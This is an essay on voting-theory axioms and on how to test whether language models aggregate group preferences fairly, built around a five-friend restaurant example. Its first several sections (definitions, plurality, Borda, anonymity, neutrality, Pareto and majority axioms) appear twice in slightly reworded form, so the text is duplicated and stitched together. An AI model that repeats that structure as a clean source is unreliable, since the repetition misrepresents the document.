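# Whether language models respect social choice axioms when aggregating preferences

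## What do voting axioms require of whoever chooses for a group?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group whose members disagree can reach one decision. The group may be an electorate, a committee filling a post, or a few friends deciding where to have dinner, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proposed many procedures, which often give different results for the same preferences. To compare them, theorists define axioms, which are properties that a sensible procedure ought to have, and work out which procedures satisfy which axioms.

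A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same job. Someone pastes the wishes of five friends into a prompt and asks for one restaurant, and the model names one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as a function f that takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n people and returns an outcome, Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). For a fixed request, f is a social choice function, which voting theorists have long studied. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students about university courses, while education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions each state what they want from its answers. The definition covers any way of computing f, from a hand calculation to a neural network.

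An aggregator is anything that turns several people's preferences into one group choice, whether a formula or a language model. A ballot is one person's stated preferences, given as a ranking, a set of ratings or a paragraph of text. A profile, written P, is the complete set of ballots for one decision.

### Five people and three restaurants

Ana, Bob, Carla, Dario and Eve want to eat together, and the restaurants are R, G and B.

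| | Ana | Bob | Carla | Dario | Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | R | R | B | B | B |
| 2nd | G | G | R | R | R |
| 3rd | B | B | G | G | G |

The profile comes from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) used it with colours instead of restaurants. They criticised the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, which they argue would favour R here although most people want B. Their claim is about training and does not settle what a finished model does with five ballots in its prompt.

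The plurality rule counts only the first choice on each ballot, so B wins with three votes to two for R and none for G. B also beats both R and G head-to-head, 3 to 2 each time. An option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should be elected.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to add up points. Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins. R gets two points each from Ana and Bob and one each from the other three, for a total of 7. B gets two points each from those three and none from Ana or Bob, for a total of 6. G gets 2, so R wins.

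An option's Borda total equals the number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. R receives 2 votes against B and 5 against G, for a total of 7, while B receives 3 against each opponent, for a total of 6. Condorcet's method considers only who wins each contest, but Borda's also counts the margin, so R's 5 to 0 win over G more than makes up for its 3 to 2 loss to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the debate over which of the two winners to elect is still open, and that both sides have defenders today.

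Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, define these as rules that give each place in a ranking a fixed number of points and pick the option with the highest total. With three options, plurality gives 1, 0 and 0 points for first, second and third place, and Borda gives 2, 1 and 0.

At this dinner, B leaves two people with their last choice, while R leaves nobody with worse than their second. The least-misery rule decides on this basis, choosing the option whose lowest rating is highest. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, study the version for rankings under the name maxmin. Maxmin picks R, since B and G are each ranked last by someone.

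Ratings carry information that rankings lack. Suppose Ana and Bob rate R at 9, G at 4 and B at 3, while Carla, Dario and Eve rate B at 10, R at 4 and G at 1. The additive rule, which chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings, picks B with 36 points, against 30 for R and 11 for G. The least-misery rule picks R, whose lowest rating is 4, against 3 for B. If Carla, Dario and Eve rate R at 9 instead of 4, everyone's ranking stays the same, but the additive rule now picks R over B by 45 to 36.

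There are respectable arguments for both R and B, so an aggregator that names either one has not made a mistake just by doing so. Most of the axioms concern how its answers to two profiles, related in a known way, should compare, rather than which restaurant is right.

### Treating people and options alike

Anonymity is the requirement that exchanging ballots between voters does not change the result. With π for any such exchange,

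f(πP) = f(P).

If Ana and Carla trade ballots, two people still rank R, G, B and three still rank B, R, G. Anonymity therefore requires an aggregator to choose the same option before and after the trade. The most extreme violation is a dictatorship, which always chooses one person's first choice. If that person is Ana, it chooses R before the trade and B after it. Giving Ana's ballot double weight is a milder violation.

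Bachmann and colleagues have two reservations about anonymity. First, a decision may affect some people more than others (say Eve is the only one with a food allergy), and anonymity rules out giving those people more say. Second, an aggregator can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone. If it always picks R, exchanging ballots changes nothing, so a perfect score on anonymity alone means very little.

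Neutrality is the counterpart for options: renaming the options renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else. With σ for any renaming,

f(σP) = σ(f(P)).

If R and B trade places on every ballot, two people now rank B, G, R and three rank R, B, G. If B won before, R must win now, and vice versa. An aggregator that picks R both times favours R for a reason that isn't in the ballots, so the aggregator that always names R fails this requirement. For a language model, that reason might be the label itself, or something the model learned in training about a restaurant with that name.

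### Responding to what the ballots contain

Equal treatment does not guarantee that the ballots count for anything, and several further axioms deal with that. The weakest is unanimity: if every ballot puts x first, then f(P) = x. It has no application to the five friends, who share no first choice. Pareto efficiency does. It requires that an option is never chosen if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Writing x ≽ᵢ y when voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x ≻ᵢ y when voter i likes x strictly more,

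if x ≽ᵢ y for every i and x ≻ᵢ y for some i, then f(P) ≠ y.

All five friends rank R above G, so G is Pareto-dominated, and an aggregator that sends them to G violates the Pareto axiom. Plurality, Borda and the least-misery rule split between R and B, but none picks G.

Pareto efficiency is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a sixth friend joins and ranks G first. The other five still prefer R to G, but the axiom no longer excludes G, because the sixth would be worse off with R. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an option can be Pareto-efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

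Two stronger axioms give majorities their way. The majority criterion is that if more than half the ballots put x first, then f(P) = x. Condorcet consistency is that a Condorcet winner, where one exists, must be chosen: with N(x, y) for the number of ballots that rank x above y,

if N(x, y) > N(y, x) for every other option y, then f(P) = x.

On the running profile, both axioms require B, so Borda and least misery violate both. Anyone who thinks R is a decent compromise will see this as an objection to the axioms, and a model's choice of R is consistent with one side of that old dispute. I would treat it as less serious than favouring Ana.

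## What do voting axioms require of whoever chooses for a group?

Social choice theory studies how a group whose members disagree can reach one decision. The group may be an electorate, a committee filling a post, or a few friends deciding where to have dinner, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proposed many procedures for making such decisions, and these often give different results for the same preferences. To compare them, theorists write down properties that a sensible procedure ought to have, called axioms, and work out which procedures satisfy each one.

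A language model can also choose for a group. Someone pastes the wishes of five friends into a prompt and asks for one restaurant, and the model names one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) represent an AI system as a function f that takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n people and returns an outcome, Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). When the request is fixed, f is a social choice function, the object that voting theorists study. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students about university courses, while education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions each state what they want from its answers. The definition does not depend on how f computes the outcome, so f could be a simple sum or a neural network.

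An aggregator is anything that turns several people's preferences into one group choice, such as a formula or a language model. A ballot is one person's stated preferences, given as a ranking, a set of ratings or a paragraph of text. A profile, written P, is the complete set of ballots for one decision.

### Five people and three restaurants

Ana, Bob, Carla, Dario and Eve want to eat together, and the restaurants are R, G and B.

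| | Ana | Bob | Carla | Dario | Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | R | R | B | B | B |
| 2nd | G | G | R | R | R |
| 3rd | B | B | G | G | G |

The profile comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colours in place of restaurants. They argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback would favour R here, although most people want B. That claim is about training and does not show what a finished model does with five ballots in its prompt.

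Under the plurality rule, each ballot counts only for its first choice, so B wins with three votes to two for R and none for G. B also beats both R and G by 3 to 2 in head-to-head votes. An option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should win.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to add up points. Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins. R gets two points each from Ana and Bob and one each from the other three, for a total of 7. B gets two points from each of those three and none from Ana and Bob, for a total of 6. G gets a total of 2, so R wins.

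An option's Borda total equals the number of votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests. R gets 2 votes against B and all 5 against G, for a total of 7, while B gets 3 against each opponent, for a total of 6. Condorcet looked only at who won each contest, whereas Borda also counted by how much, so R's 5 to 0 win over G more than makes up for its 3 to 2 loss to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the debate between them as unsettled, with defenders on both sides.

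Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules, which give each place in a ranking a fixed number of points and pick the option with the highest total (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024, *Voting with Partial Orders*). With three options, plurality gives 1, 0 and 0 points for first, second and third place, and Borda gives 2, 1 and 0.

Another way to choose the dinner is the least-misery rule, which picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, study the version for rankings under the name maxmin. Maxmin picks R here, because nobody ranks R below second, while two people rank B last and at least one ranks G last.

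Ratings carry information that rankings lack. Suppose Ana and Bob rate R at 9, G at 4 and B at 3, while Carla, Dario and Eve rate B at 10, R at 4 and G at 1. The additive rule, which chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings, picks B with 36 points, against 30 for R and 11 for G. The least-misery rule picks R, whose lowest rating is 4, against 3 for B and 1 for G. If Carla, Dario and Eve raise their rating of R from 4 to 9, every ranking stays the same, but the additive rule now picks R, by 45 points to 36.

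There are respectable arguments for both R and B, so naming either one is not in itself a mistake. Many of the axioms compare the answers an aggregator gives to two profiles related in a known way, rather than determining which restaurant is right.

### Treating people and options alike

Anonymity is the requirement that exchanging ballots between voters does not change the result. With π for any such exchange,

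f(πP) = f(P).

If Ana and Carla trade ballots, two people still rank R, G, B and three still rank B, R, G, so an aggregator that answers B before the trade and R after it violates anonymity. The crudest violation is a dictatorship, such as an aggregator that always picks Ana's first choice and so answers R before the trade and B after it. Giving Ana's ballot double weight is a milder violation.

Bachmann and colleagues have two reservations about anonymity. It rules out giving more say to people whom a decision affects more, such as Eve if she is the only one with a food allergy. An aggregator can also satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone. Exchanging ballots changes nothing for an aggregator that always chooses R, so a perfect score on anonymity alone shows very little.

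Neutrality is the counterpart for options: renaming the options renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else. With σ for any renaming,

f(σP) = σ(f(P)).

If we exchange R and B on every ballot, two people rank B, G, R and three rank R, B, G. If either R or B won before, the other must win now. An aggregator that picks R both times, as the one that always names R does, fails this requirement because it favours R for a reason that isn't in the ballots. With a language model, that reason might be the label or something the model learned in training about a restaurant of that name.

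### Responding to what the ballots contain

Equal treatment does not guarantee that the ballots count for anything, and several further axioms deal with that. The weakest is unanimity: if every ballot puts x first, then f(P) = x. It has no application to the five friends, who share no first choice. Pareto efficiency does. Under this axiom an aggregator never chooses an option if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Writing x ≽ᵢ y when voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x ≻ᵢ y when voter i likes x strictly more,

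if x ≽ᵢ y for every i and x ≻ᵢ y for some i, then f(P) ≠ y.

All five friends rank R above G, so G is Pareto-dominated. An aggregator that sends them to G violates the Pareto axiom. Plurality, Borda and the least-misery rule differ on whether to pick R or B, but none picks G.

Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. Suppose a sixth friend joins and ranks G first. Five of the six still prefer R to G, but the axiom no longer excludes G, because the new friend would be worse off with R. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an option which is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else can be Pareto-efficient.

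Two stronger axioms give majorities their way. The majority criterion is that if more than half the ballots put x first, then f(P) = x. Condorcet consistency is that a Condorcet winner, where one exists, must win. With N(x, y) for the number of ballots that rank x above y,

if N(x, y) > N(y, x) for every other option y, then f(P) = x.

On the running profile, both axioms require B, so Borda and least misery violate them. Anyone who thinks R is a decent compromise will count this against the axioms. A model that answers R is taking a side in an old dispute, which is a much less serious fault than favouring Ana.

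Monotonicity is the requirement that a winning option still wins after a voter moves it up and changes nothing else:

if f(P) = x, and P′ differs from P only in that a voter has moved x up, then f(P′) = x.

Suppose the aggregator chose R for the five friends, and Eve then changes her ranking from B, R, G to R, B, G. Monotonicity requires the aggregator to still choose R, since R only gained support. Borda does choose R, with 8 points to 5 for B and 2 for G. If the aggregator had first chosen B, Eve's change would move the winner down, and monotonicity would not constrain the second answer. A tester therefore has to see the first answer before deciding which ballot to edit. Some familiar voting rules, including plurality with a runoff, also violate monotonicity.

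A related but stricter axiom, positive responsiveness, requires that if an option wins or ties for the win and some voter then moves it up, it becomes the only winner. The axiom is part of a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and positive responsiveness. If G were not on the list, anyone who accepts those four axioms would have to send the five friends to B.

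The last axiom in this group compares a whole party with its parts. Consistency, which theorists also call reinforcement, requires that if two separate groups choose the same option, the merged group chooses it too:

if f(P) = x and f(Q) = x, then f(P + Q) = x,

where P + Q is the profile that contains both groups' ballots. Say Ana and Carla ask for a restaurant on their own and get R, and Bob, Dario and Eve ask on their own and also get R. If all five then ask together and get B, the aggregator has breached consistency. Borda passes this check, in a form that allows for ties. For Ana and Carla it gives R 3 points, B 2 and G 1. For the other three it gives R and B 4 each and G 1. R is the only option that wins or ties in both groups, and R wins among the five.

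Scoring rules are the only rules for full rankings that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity, a technical condition under which enough copies of one group always outweigh a fixed opposing group. H. Peyton Young proved this in 1975, and Endriss and Fioravanti build on his theorem. But every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner violates consistency on some profile, as a proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An experimenter who penalizes a model for both missing Condorcet winners and violating consistency is holding it to a standard that no rule can meet.

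### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the requirement that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two:

if every voter orders x and y the same way in P and P′, the group orders x and y the same way in P and P′.

Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives on the running profile. Suppose Ana and Bob move G from second place to last, so that they now rank R, B, G. Nobody has changed their ranking of R against B, but the Borda totals become 8 for B, 7 for R and 0 for G, and the winner changes from R to B.

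People often illustrate the same weakness by removing an option, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues do. If G closes down, the two R supporters and three B supporters give B 3 points and R 2, so Borda picks B. With G open, it picked R. Strictly, this is a different condition, because the menu changes while each voter's order of R and B stays the same, but in both cases a restaurant that would never win determines which of the others does. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes the two conditions and notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow assumed independence from the menu without stating it.

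Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible profile of rankings into one group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives. Any other method must fail to produce a group ranking for some profiles, override a preference that everyone shares, or let third options affect how it ranks two others.

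Head-to-head majority voting satisfies independence by construction, but it can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose Ana ranks R, B, G, Bob ranks G, R, B, and Carla ranks B, G, R. R beats B by 2 to 1, B beats G by 2 to 1, and G beats R by 2 to 1. These results form a cycle, so the group's judgments are intransitive and yield no ranking. With seven voters, five options and every ranking equally probable, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of a cycle at 21.5 percent, though it adds that rankings in real electorates are almost certainly not distributed this way.

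A breach of independence should not count much against a model by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the condition as very strong and much criticised, and Borda, which many thoughtful people defend, fails it. But Arrow's theorem does not excuse a model whose answer changes when Ana and Carla trade names. The conditions listed in the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* do not include anonymity, neutrality or monotonicity, and Borda satisfies all three if it may report ties.

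### When a tie forces a breach

A tie is sometimes a defence for violating an axiom. Suppose the party is only Ana, who ranks R above B, and Bob, who ranks B above R, and the rule must give one answer. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof that no rule can then satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. If the rule answers R, then by neutrality, swapping the names R and B on both ballots must change the answer to B. But after the swap Ana ranks B above R and Bob ranks R above B, which is the original profile with the two ballots exchanged, so by anonymity the answer must still be R. Starting from the answer B leads to the same contradiction.

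When voters submit full rankings, the clash exists if and only if the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1 and allowing repeats. Xia credits this condition to the economist Hervé Moulin, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves it by another route. With two voters, the only divisor that counts is 2, so two options produce the clash. With five voters, the only one is 5. Since 3 is not a sum of fives, some rule can treat the five friends equally and their three restaurants equally and still always name one winner. With six voters, sums of 2, 3 and 6 can make any number from 2 upward, so the clash exists whenever there are at least two options.

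Such a rule can exist and still choose badly. Suppose Ana ranks R, B, G and Bob ranks B, R, G. The condition above allows an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner for two voters and three options. But swapping R and B gives the same two ballots, so the rule cannot pick either of them. It has to pick G, which both people rank last. A rule that is also Pareto-efficient exists only under a stricter condition, that no whole number from 2 up to the number of options divides the number of voters. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) gives this condition, in the form gcd(n, m!) = 1 for n voters and m options, as the one for anonymity, neutrality and a single winner alone. *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) gives it for rules that are efficient as well. That must be right, because the example fails the stricter condition and still allows a rule that meets the other three requirements.

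| Voters | Numbers of options, from 2 to 5, with a clash | The same if the rule must also be Pareto-efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | none | none |

These facts concern group sizes, but Xia has a sharper criterion for a given profile. It amounts to checking whether every option changes its name under at least one renaming that reproduces exactly the same collection of ballots. If so, no single answer can respect both axioms. In the running profile, any change of names produces a different collection, because there are two ballots of one kind and three of another. If a model's answer on that profile depends on who holds which ballot, a tie therefore cannot justify it.

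When a profile is truly symmetric, something other than the ballots has to decide, and Arribillaga and colleagues describe the two classical tie-breaking methods. Using a fixed order of the options, such as alphabetical order, preserves anonymity but violates neutrality, while following one designated voter's ranking does the reverse. Either method would look like bias to an experimenter who tested only tied profiles, but those tests would not show how the aggregator handles other profiles.

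Exact symmetry hardly matters in a large election. Xia shows that the clash applies in principle to New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, which had 13 candidates and close to a million voters, but a perfectly balanced profile there would be extremely unlikely. In a small group of friends, though, symmetry is common. If every ranking is equally likely, two people choosing between two restaurants tie half the time, and three people ranking three restaurants form a perfect three-way cycle one time in eighteen (12 of 216 possible profiles).

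The clash disappears if the aggregator may name more than one winner. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) considers a single seat for which every voter approves of the same two candidates. A rule can be neutral in this case if it returns both, but not if it must name one. Many theorists, including Endriss and Fioravanti, define a voting rule as returning a non-empty set of winners. But allowing ties can be abused. Xia observes that a rule that always returns every option, whatever the ballots contain, is anonymous and neutral.

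A lottery also works, and it still sends everyone to one restaurant. The axioms then apply to probabilities. As *A voting theory primer for rationalists* puts it, permuting the ballots must not change the probability of any outcome, and neither must permuting the candidates on all ballots (if each candidate is tracked under its new name). A fair coin satisfies both conditions in Ana and Bob's deadlock. For a three-way cycle, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives each option a probability of one third and notes that any fixed pick would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups.

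A voting rule can use randomness and still always pick a clear winner when there is one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in expected head-to-head margin. It puts all its weight on the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so the five friends always go to B. It spreads the weight only when the majorities form a cycle or tie.

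Language models are usually lotteries already, since they draw their answers at random and can reply differently to the same prompt. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to demand perfect compliance from such systems and propose counting how often they violate an axiom. A single answer of R to Ana and Bob's deadlock therefore doesn't show whether a model favors one of them. The model treats them alike if it answers R in half of many runs and still does so after the two trade ballots, but not if it picks Ana's preferred option in nine runs out of ten.

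## How can a language model be tested against a voting axiom?

A language model can be tested against a voting axiom by giving it preference profiles and counting how often its answers violate the axiom. Nobody can prove that a model satisfies an axiom the way a theorist can prove that the Borda rule satisfies monotonicity, because the Borda rule is a short formula and the model computes its answers from billions of weights. Bachmann and colleagues write such a system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, treat it as a black box, and judge only its output.

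Testing also requires Bachmann and colleagues' model to specify the set of outcomes the system could produce for a request and a way to tell which of two outcomes a person prefers, given that person's ballot. The five friends have three possible restaurants, but if they want a joint statement, the possible texts are countless. A ranking shows directly which outcome a person prefers. If the ballot is a paragraph, Bachmann and colleagues assume that machine learning supplies the comparison, for instance through a second model that predicts people's judgments. That second model's mistakes can then look like violations by the aggregator or hide real ones.

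### From a yes-or-no axiom to a violation rate

Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations of an axiom, which a tester can do by running the system on many inputs and recording each failure. They note that even some established voting rules satisfy certain properties only most of the time.

Their worked example is participation, the requirement that nobody does worse by submitting a ballot than by staying away. With ≽ᵢ for "person i likes at least as much",

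f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≽ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ).

(The paper prints the two sides in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation.) For the five friends, a tester runs one prompt with all the ballots and five more that each leave one person out. If the model answers B with everyone present and R without Ana, who prefers R, the tester records a violation because Ana would have got the restaurant she prefers by not voting.

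Such a violation rate depends heavily on the test profiles, as the paper acknowledges. If ten voters rank three restaurants at random, an aggregator that always picks the same restaurant, R, violates Pareto efficiency in only about one profile in 500, because all ten voters rarely prefer the same other restaurant to R. A tester should therefore build profiles that contain a dominated option and report violations as a share of those profiles.

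With three restaurants, checking Pareto efficiency means comparing the model's answer with the other two. That is impossible when the model writes free text, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest two substitutes:

- **Sampling alternatives.** The tester keeps the model's answer, draws other possible answers, and counts how often one of them Pareto-dominates it. This requires a good understanding of the possible outputs, since a careless sampler may never draw the better answer. The people concerned could also propose alternatives themselves.
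- **Comparing with no input.** The tester runs the same request without any ballots. If the group would prefer that answer under the axiom, the ballots have made the result worse.

The paper calls the comparison with no input more practical, but it misses many violations. If the model sends the friends to G both with and without their ballots, the comparison detects no violation. Both methods can find violations, but neither can rule them out.

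### Paired prompts

For most of the other axioms, the tester has to compare the model's answers to related profiles, which takes at least two prompts. The table shows the tests for the five friends.

| Axiom | What the tester changes | The model passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity, by name | Ana and Carla trade names; the rankings stay where they are in the prompt | it names the same restaurant |
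| Anonymity, by order | The five lines appear in a new order, each name still beside its own ranking | it names the same restaurant |
| Neutrality | R and B trade labels everywhere in the prompt | its answer changes label too, or stays G |
| Monotonicity | One voter moves the restaurant that won up a place | that restaurant still wins |
| Consistency | Two groups ask separately, then together | all five get the restaurant that both groups got |

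Anonymity has two rows because exchanging ballots changes both the name and the position attached to each ranking. If Ana and Carla keep their places in the list and trade rankings, either change could affect the answer. Trading only the names isolates the effect of names, and moving each name together with its ranking isolates the effect of position.

To test neutrality, the tester has to track restaurants rather than letters. If the model answers "R" both before and after R and B trade labels, it has switched restaurants, which counts as a flip. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) likewise reorder multiple-choice options and translate each letter back to its option before comparing answers. The order in which the menu lists the restaurants needs a separate test that keeps the labels fixed. The restaurants should have invented names, because a model might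 avoid a real restaurant that it learned in training has closed, which violates neutrality but for a good reason.

Everything except the change being tested must stay fixed: the wording of the request, the format of the ballots, the instructions about how to answer, the model version and its settings. Each prompt should start a fresh conversation so the model cannot see its earlier answer. The two prompts should also run at about the same time, because companies update models without changing their names. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) guards against this by collecting a fresh comparison set at the same time as it rechecks its baseline with more reruns, instead of relying on the older data.

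Changing only one thing is easier in a ranking than in text. A tester who rewrites "I could live with R" as "I'd love R" has raised R, but may also have changed how strongly worded the whole ballot seems.

### Why a flip rate needs a repeat rate

Suppose a tester swaps Ana's and Carla's names in 200 profiles, and the model changes its choice of restaurant in 36 of them, a flip rate of 18 percent. The tester then runs identical prompts twice, and the answer changes in 20 of 200 cases, or 10 percent. Over half of the flip rate would therefore be expected even if the names had no effect. The remaining 8 percentage points are the evidence for a name effect. If the two rates are independent, a 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 15 points. With the same rates in 100 profiles, the interval would include zero.

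It is tempting to conclude that the names matter in 8 percent of profiles. A little algebra shows why that doesn't follow. Say only R and B are in contention, and the model names R with probability p on the original prompt and q on the one with traded names. Two answers, one to each prompt, differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the other. Subtracting the average of those two repeat rates from the flip rate leaves

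excess = (p − q)².

An average excess of 8 points could mean that swapping the names always reverses the choice in 8 percent of profiles and has no effect in the rest. It could equally mean that in 32 percent of profiles the swap takes the model from always choosing R to choosing it half the time, since the excess in each of those profiles is (1 − ½)², or a quarter. Distinguishing these cases requires running each prompt many times.

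The formula also requires the tester to repeat both prompts. Suppose the model names R in 60 percent of runs before the trade and 90 percent after it, which is a large effect. The flip rate between the two prompts is 42 percent, but two runs of the original prompt differ 48 percent of the time, so a tester who repeated only that prompt would find fewer flips than noise alone produces. Two runs of the second prompt differ 18 percent of the time. The average of these two repeat rates is 33 percent, and the flip rate exceeds it by 9 points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 change in the probability of naming R.

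Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how much a repetition baseline can matter. They gave three OpenAI models multiple-choice exam questions with the options in different orders, and also asked the questions twice in the same order. For gpt-6.1-sol, 1.6 percent of answers changed on reordering and 1.7 percent on repetition. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.7 and 6.2 percent. Only gpt-6-luna changed more often on reordering by a margin larger than the sampling error, at 21.0 percent against 16.8 percent.

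They also compared two calls with different orderings against two identical calls. Across all four orderings, gpt-6-luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2 percent of questions, but four calls give more chances for a change than two. Comparing that figure with a repeat rate from two calls would make the order effect look much larger than it is. Paruchuri and colleagues also match the number of calls, comparing six different orderings with six identical calls.

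The baseline hardly matters when an order effect is much larger than the noise. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias, reruns changed at most 4.2 percent of choices in the noisiest group of models, while swapping the order of the options changed 38 to 73 percent. But a tester can't know in advance whether the baseline will matter, and the noise can be substantial on group choices. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) found repeat rates from 8 to about 20 percent.

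Flip rates also don't show which voter the model favours. When the tester swaps Ana's and Carla's names, each flip follows either Ana's ranking or Carla's. Noise alone should split the flips evenly between them. If 26 of the 36 flips follow Ana and 10 follow Carla, the model probably favours Ana, regardless of the repeat rate.

### Ties, temperature and answers that vary

Tied profiles on which anonymity and neutrality conflict belong in a separate group. For these, the tester runs the model many times and checks whether its answers split evenly.

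It also helps to count close votes separately. Ok and colleagues found that models' answers to exam questions flipped mostly when the two leading options were nearly equal in probability. If close votes produce the same uncertainty, the same model will flip more often on a test set full of 3 to 2 splits than on one full of 5 to 0 splits. This is plausible but unproven for ballots, and a tester can check it by reporting both rates for each size of majority.

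Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks its next word. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable word, its answers can vary between runs. *Exact on Paper* (2026) traces part of this variation to the servers. When they processed the same requests in a different order, about 6 percent of the answers to a set of 500 maths problems switched between right and wrong. With software that makes the calculation independent of how the server groups requests, reruns reproduced the text exactly. Paruchuri and colleagues could not set the temperature for the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models they tested, because the interfaces reject the parameter.

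Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a tiny bias. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and favors R over B by 51 to 49. At temperature 0 it always answers R. If trading names shifts the split to 49 to 51, it always answers B, and the tester records a flip with no noise. If the model sampled its answers from those probabilities, the excess flip rate would be 0.0004, too small to detect. The sensible choice is the temperature at which people will actually use the model.

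Random answers distort the monotonicity test most, because the tester uses the first answer to decide which restaurant to move up. A model that ignores the ballots and names R in 60 percent of runs and B in 40 percent would appear to violate monotonicity in 48 percent of tests, even though moving a restaurant up never reduces its chances. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines monotonicity for rules that output probabilities, requiring that moving an option up not lower its probability. A tester can then pick any restaurant, move it up on one ballot and compare how often the model names it before and after.

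The same paper's version of Pareto efficiency is weaker than the usual one, requiring only that when everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets at least as much probability. A model that sent the five friends to R in half of its runs and to G in a third would pass, even though all five prefer R to G. For a dinner, it makes more sense to count every G as a failure. Testing consistency involves three prompts, and the answers to each can vary between runs, so the tester should run each prompt many times and use its most frequent answer.

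### Knowing an axiom and obeying it

A test that is much easier to run is to ask the model about the axioms. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning, includes such questions. They cover Pareto efficiency, monotonicity, dictatorship and whether the group's ranking is transitive. In one sample question, 100 voters prefer Proposal M to Proposal U, but U becomes the final decision. The model has to say whether this satisfies Pareto efficiency, and the correct answer is no.

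A correct answer shows that the model recognises a violation described to it. The model may still choose U when it has the ballots and nobody mentions Pareto. A model could also reliably avoid dominated options without being able to define them.

Some of the questions are also weaker tests than they appear. In the sample question on monotonicity, Alice wins with 40 of 100 first-place votes, her support then rises to 50, and the model has to say whether the voting scheme is monotonic. The question omits the winner of the second election. Even if Alice won again, that would not prove the scheme monotonic, because a single pair of elections can only disprove monotonicity.

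The scores are also old. GPT-4 Turbo did best of 14 models, with 63.6 percent correct across the whole benchmark, of which social choice is a small part. The follow-up, *STEER-ME* (2025), tested 27 models on supply and demand instead, so it doesn't update the results on voting axioms.

In more recent work on related tasks, Du told three 2026 models to apply either the additive rule or the least-misery rule, and they picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials. When no rule was named, each model sometimes chose the additive winner and sometimes the least-misery winner. A model's ability to apply a rule therefore doesn't predict which winner it will choose when no rule is named.

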